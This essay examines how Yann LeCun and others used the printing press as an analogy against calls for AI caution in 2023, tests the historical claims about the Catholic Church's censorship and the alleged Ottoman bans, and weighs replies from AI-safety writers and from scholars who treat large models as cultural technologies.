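# The comparison of AI with the printing press as an argument against caution about AI risk

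## How the comparison entered the AI debate in 2023

People who compare artificial intelligence with the printing press argue that AI, like printing, will do far more good than harm, and that those who would slow or restrict it are repeating the mistake of those who resisted printing after Johannes Gutenberg's invention of the 1450s. They usually cite the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire as examples of such resistance. The best-known advocate of the comparison is Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who in 2023 was chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

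Disputes over the comparison tend to mix three questions: whether the history is right, whether it is relevant to AI, and which kind of caution it counts against. A halt to research, safety rules for products and limits on who may use a model are different policies, and a precedent that counts against one may not apply to the others.

### The pause letter

The occasion for the comparison was an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers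 and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. When Kahn (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also signed.

Some signatories had existential risk in mind, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. Others worried about propaganda or jobs, and the letter covers all of these. The institute described the pause as a step back from a race towards ever larger models and denied that it wanted to halt AI development in general. As its own precedents, it listed four technologies on which society had already "hit pause", none of them a means of spreading knowledge: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities.

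Within days of the open letter calling for a pause, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety, raised printing as an objection. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he put four questions to the signatories. The first was whether their rationale would have applied to "basically any nascent technology", and his first example was the printing press. If unknown implications and misuse by terrible people were enough to justify a pause, Europe should have paused the improvement of presses to avert its religious wars, which few signatories would want to defend. A signatory can stay consistent by naming something that AI has and printing lacked. Aaronson offered one such answer on behalf of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his followers, that AI "could become to us as we are to orangutans". He thought that position coherent but did not share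 its confidence, and he said that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause.

### LeCun's conversation with Andrew Ng

On 7 April 2023, LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, held an online discussion titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers according to VentureBeat. LeCun said his first reaction to the letter was that it smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". Obscurantism, which means deliberately keeping knowledge from people, became his usual word for calls to pause or restrict AI.

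Later in the talk, LeCun used the history of the printing press to warn about regulating technology that people want. According to the published text, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said the Catholic Church resisted the press because it thought printing would destroy society. "And it did", he said, because people read the Bible for themselves, the Protestant movement followed, and Europe had religious wars for a couple of hundred years. But he argued that printing also spread the Enlightenment, science, rationalism and democracy, so its overall effect was good. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press for fear that people would think outside religious orthodoxy or threaten those in power, and a region that had been dominant in mathematics and science became "an intellectual backwater". LeCun said AI would amplify human intelligence and might bring a new renaissance,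 and he asked why anyone would want to stop that.

LeCun concedes that the Church correctly foresaw an upheaval from printing. In his telling, its error was to weigh the harm and leave out the good. This differs from the argument defenders of new technology often make, that warnings about AI are probably exaggerated because warnings about earlier technologies were. LeCun's version doesn't require him to play down the wars of religion, but it is easier to challenge in another way. The good has to outweigh the harm, and people have to survive to benefit from it, which is exactly what those worried about existential risk doubt.

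LeCun's case depended less on the comparison with printing than on his other reasons for thinking such a catastrophe unlikely. He expected human-level AI at some point in the next few decades, but thought it premature to discuss making it safe before anyone had a blueprint for it, just as nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist. He also thought AI systems would have no drive to dominate people, because that drive belongs to social species and designers need not build it in. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he answered that if a small-scale trial revealed real harm, the developer should stop deploying that product. He pointed to the first cars, which had poor brakes and no seat belts, faults that people fixed as they went along. He saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technological advances. The comparison with printing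 depends on that claim, because if AI does differ in kind, the history of printing is weak evidence about it.

Ng accepted that some research should be restricted. He approved of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment measures for work with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources), because a new pathogen could escape from a laboratory and infect people. He saw no realistic way for an AI to escape. On that view, he and the signatories disagree about whether advanced AI is more like a virus or a book, and comparing AI to the printing press assumes that it is more like a book.

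LeCun supported some regulation. He said governments should step in when products endanger the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but should not regulate research and development. In the same conversation, however, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, and that whether to stop product development was an open question. The institute had asked for a pause on training systems beyond GPT-4, which by LeCun's own account of the industry looks largely like product development. To support his charge of obscurantism, he also needed to claim that a pause would deprive the world of knowledge it could use to make AI safer. He did claim this, but gave no example.

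He was also fairly gentle about Bengio's motives and did not suggest that Bengio wanted to keep people ignorant. When asked why Bengio had signed, he said Bengio was an old friend with somewhat different political opinions, who distrusted companies that controlled a technology for profit and disliked secrecy in research.

### The printing press in the Senate, and the BBC remarks

Five weeks later, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri used the comparison differently at a US Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely and led to greater liberty, or like the atom bomb, a huge breakthrough whose consequences still haunt the world. Hawley said he did not know, because "the answer has not yet been written", and he thought it was partly up to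 Congress and the American people to write it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chose the hopeful half of the question. CNN (2023) reported that he called the current boom a potential "printing press moment" that required safeguards, and told the senators that government intervention would be critical to limiting the risks of increasingly powerful models. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* highlighted his remark that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". When Hawley pressed him on whether language models could manipulate undecided voters, Altman compared AI with the image editor Photoshop. He said that doctored pictures had fooled many people until the public learned what the software could do, and that AI would be "like that on steroids".

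Hawley and Altman thought AI might turn out like the printing press if policy was good. LeCun thought AI was already like the printing press, and saw this as a reason to keep policy away from research.

The gap widened at the end of the month, when Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on the danger of extinction from AI. Nobody from Meta signed it (Fortune, 2023). Two weeks later in Paris, LeCun called such fears "preposterous", speaking at a Meta press event and then at the Viva Tech trade fair. *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023) and *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) both reported his dismissal. He told the BBC that intelligent computers would create "a new renaissance for humanity", as the internet and the printing press had done, and TechSpot and 21st Century Chronicle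 repeated the remark.

That week he also compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. The turbojet did not exist yet, he said, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. He added that if developers realised a system was not safe, they would simply not build it. This is also a kind of caution, but it leaves the decision to the developers. It works if they can recognise the danger beforehand and are willing to stop, and much of the pause letter expresses doubt on both points.

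### Typewriters and calligraphers

By the autumn the argument had moved from research towards access. LeCun was campaigning for open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This was Meta's policy for its Llama models. In November 2023 he posted on X that in 1983, while people in the free world were starting to play with personal computers, the Ceaușescu regime in Romania required a licence to own a typewriter. He wrote that obscurantism also includes preventing people from exchanging knowledge. The example fits the dispute over access better than it fits the pause letter, because the Romanian state was restricting who could use an existing machine, not research on typewriters.

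The typewriter comparison also implies a motive, because a dictatorship that licenses typewriters is afraid of what its citizens will write. In December LeCun generalized the point, writing that technologies that increase communication and knowledge always meet opposition from those "who want control and fear other humans". This was a much harsher account of his opponents than the one he had given of Bengio in April. The same month *Wired* published Steven Levy's interview with LeCun, which introduced him as believing that AI will take over the world but will not subjugate humans.

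Omar Al Olama of the United Arab Emirates, the world's first minister for AI, told a version of the Ottoman story at a business forum in Abu Dhabi on 28 November 2023. In his account, reported in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023), three groups came to Sultan Selim I in 1515. The calligraphers said they would lose their jobs. The religious scholars said people would print false versions of the Quran and corrupt society, which Al Olama likened to today's worry about misinformation. The sultan's advisers said nobody knew what the technology would do, and proposed banning it, watching what happened to other societies and then reconsidering. Al Olama said the ban lasted 200 years and made the region lose its lead. He still wanted governments to take a middle course, train officials who could regulate well, and help workers through the change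 with reskilling, new tools or early retirement.

LeCun shared the minister's story on X and later added it to his own version of the analogy. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had been proud of thinking up the analogy until he found that someone else had thought of it first. CEO Interviews' *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024) transcribes the passage. LeCun now said that the ban applied only to Arabic and that printers in the empire could produce books in Latin or Hebrew. He had thought the rulers wanted to protect religious dogma and their control over the population, until Al Olama gave him another reason, which was to protect a powerful corporation of calligraphers. "Who are we protecting by banning AI?" he asked. He then said that the economists he consulted expected a gradual shift between professions and no mass unemployment.

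Within a year, the explanation of the ban changed from fear of free thought to protection of the calligraphers' trade. Whether either explanation matches what the sultans did is a question for historians of printing. The calligrapher version can be used to answer people who want to hold AI back to save jobs, but it has little bearing on fears of extinction. The part of Al Olama's account closest to the pause letter is the advisers' proposal to stop, watch and reconsider, and LeCun left the advisers out when he retold the story to Fridman.

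### The argument in premises

LeCun never set the argument out formally. Assembled from his statements and Al Olama's, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Printing did great harm, including two centuries of religious war, and far more good.
2. AI is like printing in the ways that matter: it makes people smarter, and societies can survive its harms and correct them.
3. So AI will do far more good than harm.
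4. The Ottoman Empire banned printing and fell behind because of it.
5. So a society that stops or restricts AI will fall behind too.
6. Those who resisted printing were protecting their doctrine, their power or their trade.
7. Those who urge caution about AI have similar motives.
8. So governments should leave AI research alone, and regulate products where real harm appears.

The list contains three separate claims, and a person could accept any one of them without the others.

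The claim that AI will do good on balance depends mostly on the second half of premise 2. Suppose AI has a probability *p* of ending in an irrecoverable loss *L*, and otherwise yields a net benefit *B*. Its expected value is then (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. Printing is some evidence about *B*, because it shows that the benefits of a knowledge technology can eventually outweigh very large harms. It is hardly evidence about *p*, since even the Church in LeCun's story didn't expect the press to end the human race. LeCun partly conceded this in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. He accepted that people who believe the risks are existential have no trade-off to make, but called that belief "a big jump".

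The argument that restriction makes a society fall behind assumes that its rivals don't adopt the same restriction. In the story, the Ottomans lost ground to neighbours who printed. A country that paused AI development alone might well fall behind too, but the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause that included all key actors, which would leave no one to fall behind. Ng objected that such an agreement would be unworkable among competing laboratories and countries. He may have been right, but his objection is about enforcement and doesn't depend on the history of printing. The proposed pause was also much shorter than the ban in the story, at six months or somewhat more compared with two centuries. Ng thought human-level AI was fifty years away and doubted that a six-month pause would help much. If six months is too short to help, it is also too short for a country to fall far behind.

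The claim about motives is the weakest of the three, because a calligrapher with a living to protect may still be right about what the press will do. It also poorly fits the people who called for caution in 2023. The signatories of the pause letter included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who ran AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction. In the comparison, they correspond to printers rather than calligraphers. LeCun answered that makers of closed models stood to gain from rules that would restrict open ones. He may have had a point, but he worked for a company that was giving its models away and stood to lose from the same rules.

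## What the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire did about printing

Some of LeCun's claims about the history of printing are much better supported than others. The Catholic Church did censor printed books, though it welcomed the press at first. The evidence for an Ottoman ban comes from one unreliable French author, and the claim that the ban made the region fall behind is mostly conjecture.

### The Church as customer and censor

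The Church was one of the first customers of the press. In 1454 and 1455 printers in Mainz, Gutenberg's city, produced letters of indulgence, forms on which a cleric filled in the name of someone who had given money to defend Cyprus against the Turks. These forms are among the oldest dated pieces of European printing. By 1465 two German printers, Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, had set up Italy's first press in the Benedictine abbey of Subiaco, east of Rome. In 1470 two teachers at the Sorbonne, the theological college in Paris, brought the city's first press to the college.

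The Catholic Church began regulating printing about thirty years after its invention. In an edict of 1485-86, the archbishop of Mainz, Berthold von Henneberg, called printing a divine art and complained that people were misusing it for profit. He forbade the sale of books translated into German unless university scholars had approved them, because he doubted that untrained readers could find the true meaning of sacred texts. Pope Innocent VIII demanded prior censorship (official approval of a text before printing) more widely in a bull of 1487. Alexander VI repeated the demand for parts of Germany in 1501, under threat of excommunication.

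At the Fifth Lateran Council in May 1515, Pope Leo X ruled that every book throughout the Church had to be examined before it was printed, by his own officials in Rome and by a bishop and an inquisitor elsewhere. He began the decree by praising printing, which he said had, with God's help, let people own many books at small expense. He then complained of books that contained errors of faith or attacked people's reputations. A printer who ignored the rule would have his books burned, pay a fine of a hundred ducats, be barred from printing for a year and face excommunication. In 1559 Paul IV went much further with the Index, a list of forbidden books that banned everything by several hundred authors.

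LeCun is right that the Church tried to control printing, but it never tried to abolish the press. He also credits the Church with more foresight than it had. The churchmen of 1485 to 1515 worried about heresy, slander and bad translations, and their decrees contain no prediction of a Protestant movement or a century of war. The Index, the harshest of the measures, came four decades after Martin Luther's protest of 1517.

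### Monks, scribes and the vicar of Croydon

Popular accounts of resistance to the press rely heavily on a few individuals. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes one of them, Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano who complained to the Doge in the early 1470s and was ignored. De Strata wrote that printers "basely flood the market" with sexually suggestive books, so cheap that anyone could buy them, and that even young girls were learning sin from Ovid. He also complained that printers were guzzling wine while the Italian writer lived "like a beast in a stall". His monastery earned a good deal of its income from handwritten books.

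Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in Germany, defended copying by hand in a treatise of the 1490s. He thought copying was good for a monk's soul, and he had the treatise printed. Freethink's *People destroyed printing presses out of fear* therefore describes him poorly when it puts him among monks who feared for their jobs. It also quotes his view that printed books were "often deficient in spelling and appearance". His complaint about errors was reasonable, and Ottoman readers later made the same one about Arabic books from Europe.

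Freethink also claims that the scribes' guilds of Paris drove out Gutenberg's financier, Johann Fust, by accusing him of witchcraft, and that guilds all over Europe smashed presses. It gives no source for either story, and historians of printing generally treat the Fust story as a legend. Some economic historians do say that the Paris scribes delayed the press there, but by no more than twenty years.

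In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon as saying, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." The passage doesn't name the vicar or give the occasion. Without a document from the period, the wording is best treated as tradition. Even if the quotation is genuine, it records the opinion of one parish priest, and Church policy by then was to license printers.

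### The alleged bans of 1485 and 1515

In the usual version of the Ottoman story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, came across this claim while reading for a graduate exam and set out to find the orders, which led to her article *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). Blair (2023), who had taught Schwartz book history, describes her search.

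Schwartz traced the citations back to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a Franciscan priest who had travelled in the Near East. Thevet wrote that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death, in 1483 (later versions usually say 1485), and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet gave no evidence and knew no Arabic, and Blair mentions that he was once sued by the author of a travel account he had published without credit. In the late eighteenth century, an official of the French royal library cited the order of 1515 from "manuscript notes" that nobody has since identified. Schwartz suspected that Thevet was the source there too. The historian Bernard Lewis later repeated the claim in widely read books, which gave it much of its modern authority.

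She found only two surviving sultans' decrees on printing from before the nineteenth century, and neither bans it. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, after people had seized their goods. In 1727 Ahmed III permitted a press in Istanbul. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025), the fullest recent history of early Ottoman printing, also reports that no archival evidence supports Thevet. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the claims unfounded.

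Schwartz concluded that European scholars had invented the ban to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. *Did Ottoman sultans ban print?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted that conclusion in April 2023, the same month LeCun told Ng's audience that the Ottomans had stopped the press.

Pearse (2009), by contrast, thinks there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", because Muslims did not print books and several visitors reported a prohibition. In *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post later updated with long extracts from Schwartz, he points out that the loss of an order proves little unless we know how many orders of that age survive. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers could not print in Arabic type. Another French traveller, Nicolas de Nicolay, wrote the same about Turkish and Arabic. In 1634 a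 Jewish book collector, Jacob Roman, planned to set the Arabic part of a book in Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want" printing in Arabic type.

These reports are better evidence than Thevet's, but they concern only what Jews and Christians could print. A sultan might well have kept non-Muslims away from the script of the Quran without forbidding Muslims to use a press. Language Hat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?* discusses the work of Anton Howes, a historian of invention, who reads the evidence this way and adds that it does not explain why Muslims themselves did not print. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the language and had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner, flatly denied that any prohibition was the reason.

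The empire had presses. Sabev dates the first to 1493, when David and Samuel ben Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, began printing Hebrew books in Istanbul, ten years after Bayezid's supposed order. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. The authorities closed some presses, usually because of quarrels among Christians. In January 1628 Janissaries, the sultan's infantry, wrecked the Greek press after Jesuit missionaries, backed by the French embassy, persuaded the court that it was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials shut an Armenian press for spreading Catholic propaganda but left the other Armenian presses alone.

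The Ottoman Empire had no general ban on printing, contrary to what LeCun said in 2023. His 2024 version, in which the ban covered only Arabic, is closer to the evidence, though a restriction on non-Muslim printers is easier to support than a ban on everyone. We can document a papal restriction on printing from 1515, but not the order Selim I supposedly issued that year.

### Müteferrika's licence

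İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam who served at the Ottoman court, founded the first press run by Muslims in the empire. He started with maps, cutting a woodblock of the Sea of Marmara in 1719-20. In 1726 he and his partner Mehmed Said, whose father had been ambassador to France, began printing an Arabic-Turkish dictionary without permission.

Müteferrika then wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing and asked for official approval. He argued that wars had destroyed many Muslim books, that copyists could not reproduce long dictionaries without errors, and that cheaper books would reach poor students. He also warned that Christians would take over the trade in Arabic books if Muslims did not enter it. The grand mufti, the empire's highest religious authority, ruled in his favour, and sixteen senior scholars wrote endorsements. Ahmed III issued the licence in July 1727.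 It covered dictionaries and works on subjects such as history, medicine, astronomy and geography, but not the Quran or works on its interpretation, the traditions of the Prophet, theology or religious law. Four learned men were to check the proofs.

Printing did meet opposition in the Ottoman Empire. César de Saussure, a Swiss writer, said in a letter of 1732 that calligraphers had complained to the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, and almost started a riot. The historian Erhan Afyoncu has since found an order in which Ahmed III, responding to two objectors, declared it improper to reproduce Quranic verses in printed books. Sabev doubts the often repeated story that calligraphers carried their pens through the streets in a coffin, for which he finds no documentation.

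Calligraphers and religious objectors, who appear in Al Olama's version of the story, did play a part. But the evidence has them taking their objections to a grand vizier in the 1720s, two centuries after Selim I, and getting a compromise that reserved religious books for the copyists rather than a ban on printing. The compromise somewhat resembles the Church's system, since in both cases religious scholars checked texts before publication, but the Church allowed religious books to be printed.

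The licence had a limited effect. Müteferrika published sixteen works before the press closed in 1747. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. The first officially approved Ottoman printing of the Quran came in 1874.

### Why Muslims started so late

The ban is in doubt, so historians still have to explain the gap of well over two centuries between Gutenberg and Müteferrika. Part of the gap may appear only because earlier printed texts were lost. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts from the 1690s printed from woodblocks in Arabic script. The Ottoman government may have ordered them, or they may be forgeries, but in either case they are not evidence of book printing.

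Some economists explain the Ottoman restrictions by the sultan's need for legitimacy. A sultan could rule more easily if religious scholars told his subjects that his rule was lawful, and those scholars owed their standing partly to controlling how knowledge was passed on. Mass printing threatened that control, so the sultan had a reason to restrict it. By 1450, European kings depended less on the Church for their legitimacy, so they had less to lose from printing. The theory accounts well for the exclusion of religious books in 1727, and for why the Ottomans readily adopted European guns but held back on the press.

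It fits the behaviour of the scholars less well. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars and calligraphers helped to run the Ottoman presses. Senior judges revived Müteferrika's press after his death, a professor from a religious college directed the Imperial Press founded in 1797, and calligraphers shaped the look of its books. Most of the paper's evidence comes from after 1727, so it can't rule out earlier hostility, but it does make it hard to believe that these groups saw printing as a mortal threat.

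European visitors in the seventeenth century most often said that the press was held back to protect the livelihood of scribes. Marsigli put the number of copyists in Istanbul at 90,000, which seems very high for one city. Visitors also repeated one another, and in 1688 the Venetian envoy Giovanni Battista Donado rejected this explanation, because he thought the Turks feared that contact with Christians would profane their religion. The scribes clearly mattered in the 1720s, when the settlement protected their most valuable work, but it is a stretch to say they had held back the press since the fifteenth century.

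Unsold stock is evidence that demand for printed books was weak. The Medici press in Rome printed scholarly works in Arabic in the 1590s, partly for sale in the East. An eighteenth-century inventory still listed 810 unsold copies of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, 1,129 of a geography by al-Idrisi and 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid. Antoine Galland, the French translator of the *Arabian Nights*, saw that an Istanbul bookseller had long been unable to sell the printed Avicenna, while handwritten copies sold for far more. Students and scholars could copy what they needed, and libraries and second-hand dealers supplied the rest. Sabev concludes that the Ottoman attitude to printing was closer to indifference than to hostility.

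The cost of Arabic type made the market even harder for printers. Arabic letters join up and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. Howes writes that a typical European type case was about 3 feet wide and had about 150 compartments, while an early Ottoman one reportedly measured 18 feet and had 900.

Demand and cost seem to me to explain more than any prohibition does, though they can't be cleanly separated from religion. Readers distrusted European editions partly because of their many errors, and the books they wanted most were the religious ones that Müteferrika could not print. Some demand also went unmet. An early seventeenth-century Italian traveller reported that only four copies of the dictionary Müteferrika later printed were available in Istanbul.

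### Did the lack of printing cause Ottoman decline?

The timing fits poorly with the idea that a lack of presses weakened the empire. Selim I conquered Syria and Egypt in the two years after his supposed ban, and an Ottoman army was still strong enough to besiege Vienna in 1683. Many historians of the empire also reject the idea of a single long decline from the sixteenth century. None of the work on Ottoman printing described here shows that the absence of presses caused military or scientific failure. Schwartz objected to the question itself, because it assumes that print must revolutionize any society that adopts it. The modest results of Müteferrika's press are consistent with her view, although sixteen titles are too few to settle the matter.

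The best evidence that going without presses did harm comes from Europe. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew about 60 per cent faster. Since printers may have chosen promising places, Dittmar also used distance from Mainz to predict which cities got a press early, and again found a large effect. This method works only if being near Mainz did not help a city in some other way. We also can't infer what a press would have done for Istanbul or Cairo from European towns, which had their own scripts, merchants and readers.

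In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin, another economist, also used distance from Mainz to study religion. He estimated that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. His estimate supports LeCun's claim that printing helped spread the Reformation, but it doesn't show how much of the later warfare printing caused, since princes and dynasties had their own reasons to fight.

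Printing also spread harmful ideas. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (2024), Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao compared the dates of witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication of witch-hunting manuals. Trials became more common after new editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a guide to finding and prosecuting witches that the friar Heinrich Kramer first published in the 1480s. Cities also copied neighbours that held trials. Church censorship did not stop the book. Kramer opened it with a bull against witchcraft by Innocent VIII, the pope who demanded prior censorship in 1487.

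## How AI-safety writers and others answered the comparison

Most of the people who answered LeCun agreed that printing had done far more good than harm, and argued about whether that implies anything about AI.

### A list of false alarms

On 22 June 2023 LeCun took part in a Munk Debate, one of a series of public debates held in Toronto, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. This time LeCun cited printing as one example among others. He said that Socrates opposed writing because people would lose their memory, that the Catholic Church opposed the press because it would lose control of dogma, and that, according to some historians, the Ottoman ban on printing sped up the empire's decline. Bengio objected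 that AI was unprecedented because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. He mentioned Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper scares, and recalled the belief that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

This is the argument from past false alarms. LeCun had not used it in April, when he granted that the Church was right to expect an upheaval. The Church is an odd example of a false alarm, since it did lose control of dogma in much of northern Europe. His answer to Bengio is also weaker than it sounds, because the computers of the 1970s could not design their own successors. Their never having done so is little evidence about machines that might.

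AI-safety writers replied that the list suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members that survived. Writing, printing and trains are still with us partly because they proved safe enough to keep. People also warned about passenger airships and certain pesticides and food additives. Those warnings were right, and people largely gave up the products, so nobody cites them as examples of groundless fears.

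An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 new technologies prove harmful, and that people warned about 15 of the harmful ones and 45 of the safe ones.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning given | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| No warning | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

In the full table, 25 per cent of the technologies that drew a warning were harmful (15 of 60), twice the rate among those that drew none (12.5 per cent). If society abandons the 20 harmful technologies, anyone who looks only at the 80 still in use will find 45 warnings, all of them wrong, and may mistakenly conclude that warnings are worthless.

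LeCun's argument still has some force, because three in four warnings in the example are false. Nobody knows the real proportion. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted in 2024 that anyone had compared how often people panic over nothing with how often they ignore a real danger, as they did with tobacco and leaded petrol. He admitted that his own side uses single examples too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake proves as little as a single false alarm does. How the speaker found the example also matters. A case picked at random from all past warnings would be weak evidence, but one taken from an archive of failed warnings is hardly evidence at all.

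A defender of LeCun could accept the point about selection but argue that it supports him, because regulators and customers weed out dangerous technologies and so will weed out dangerous AI. That is reasonable to expect for most harms. But regulators and customers usually learn that a product is dangerous only after it has injured people, and they can respond only if people survive. Nobody could look back on a true warning of human extinction, so every such warning that people can look back on was false.

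The argument may still have persuaded some of the audience. The share who agreed that AI research poses an existential threat fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards. The drop is too small to prove much, particularly as the voting system failed and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought that "people have always been afraid of technology" was familiar to almost everyone, whereas the case for the risk was hard to follow without preparation. He advised safety advocates to answer such rules of thumb directly. One reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had simply made the best points.

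### A press that can write

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian and author of *Sapiens*, who signed the pause letter, had debated LeCun a month earlier in the French magazine *Le Point*. His objection does not depend on AI improving itself: "Printing presses could not write books, radios could not write music, AI can" (Grallet and Pons, 2023, *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, English text). He added that AI is the first tool able to make decisions. LeCun had compared algorithms to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill, and Harari answered that a knife can't decide how it is used.

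Harari's example was Facebook, whose managers set an algorithm to increase engagement. It did so by promoting anger and hate, which he thought nobody had intended. LeCun said this description would have been accurate around 2015 but no longer was, because the company had measured the effect, disliked it and redesigned the ranking. The two men agreed that an algorithm can have effects its designers don't want, but disagreed about whether people will be able to correct them in time. Harari thought some effects could not be corrected, such as those on an election that had already taken place.

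The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans gave the comparison with printing its best academic defence. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and printing did, and describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that a model compresses a huge body of human writing into statistical patterns, much as a market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The model isn't an agent, and making it larger won't turn it into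 one. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still called it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

This supports LeCun's analogy but not the policy he drew from it. Farrell and colleagues say that print and other cultural technologies provoked "justified concerns" about misinformation and about who would gain power. Societies dealt with print through editors, peer review and libel law, which came about because people worked to establish them. Farrell and colleagues also see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day form its own model of the world and set its own goals, but they treat how to handle such a system as a separate question.

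Mathematical results from 2026 challenge the idea that models only pass on what people already know. In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, discussed ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved with AI. He had not necessarily expected to see one of them settled in his lifetime. It concerned how fast a certain Ramsey number grows (a measure of how large a network must be before a given pattern must appear). He noted that models could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples, though he did not think they were yet better than all humans at every part of mathematics. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

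Nestor Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, still defends the cultural-technology view. He thinks mathematicians should take communal pride in such results, because the models work with ideas that mathematicians developed. He points out that Tristan Buckmaster, who announced a related result on fluids the day before OpenAI announced its own, gave considerable credit to earlier work by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But human mathematicians build on their predecessors too, and nobody calls their proofs retrieval. Harari was right on the narrow point, because a press could only copy a proof that someone had already written.

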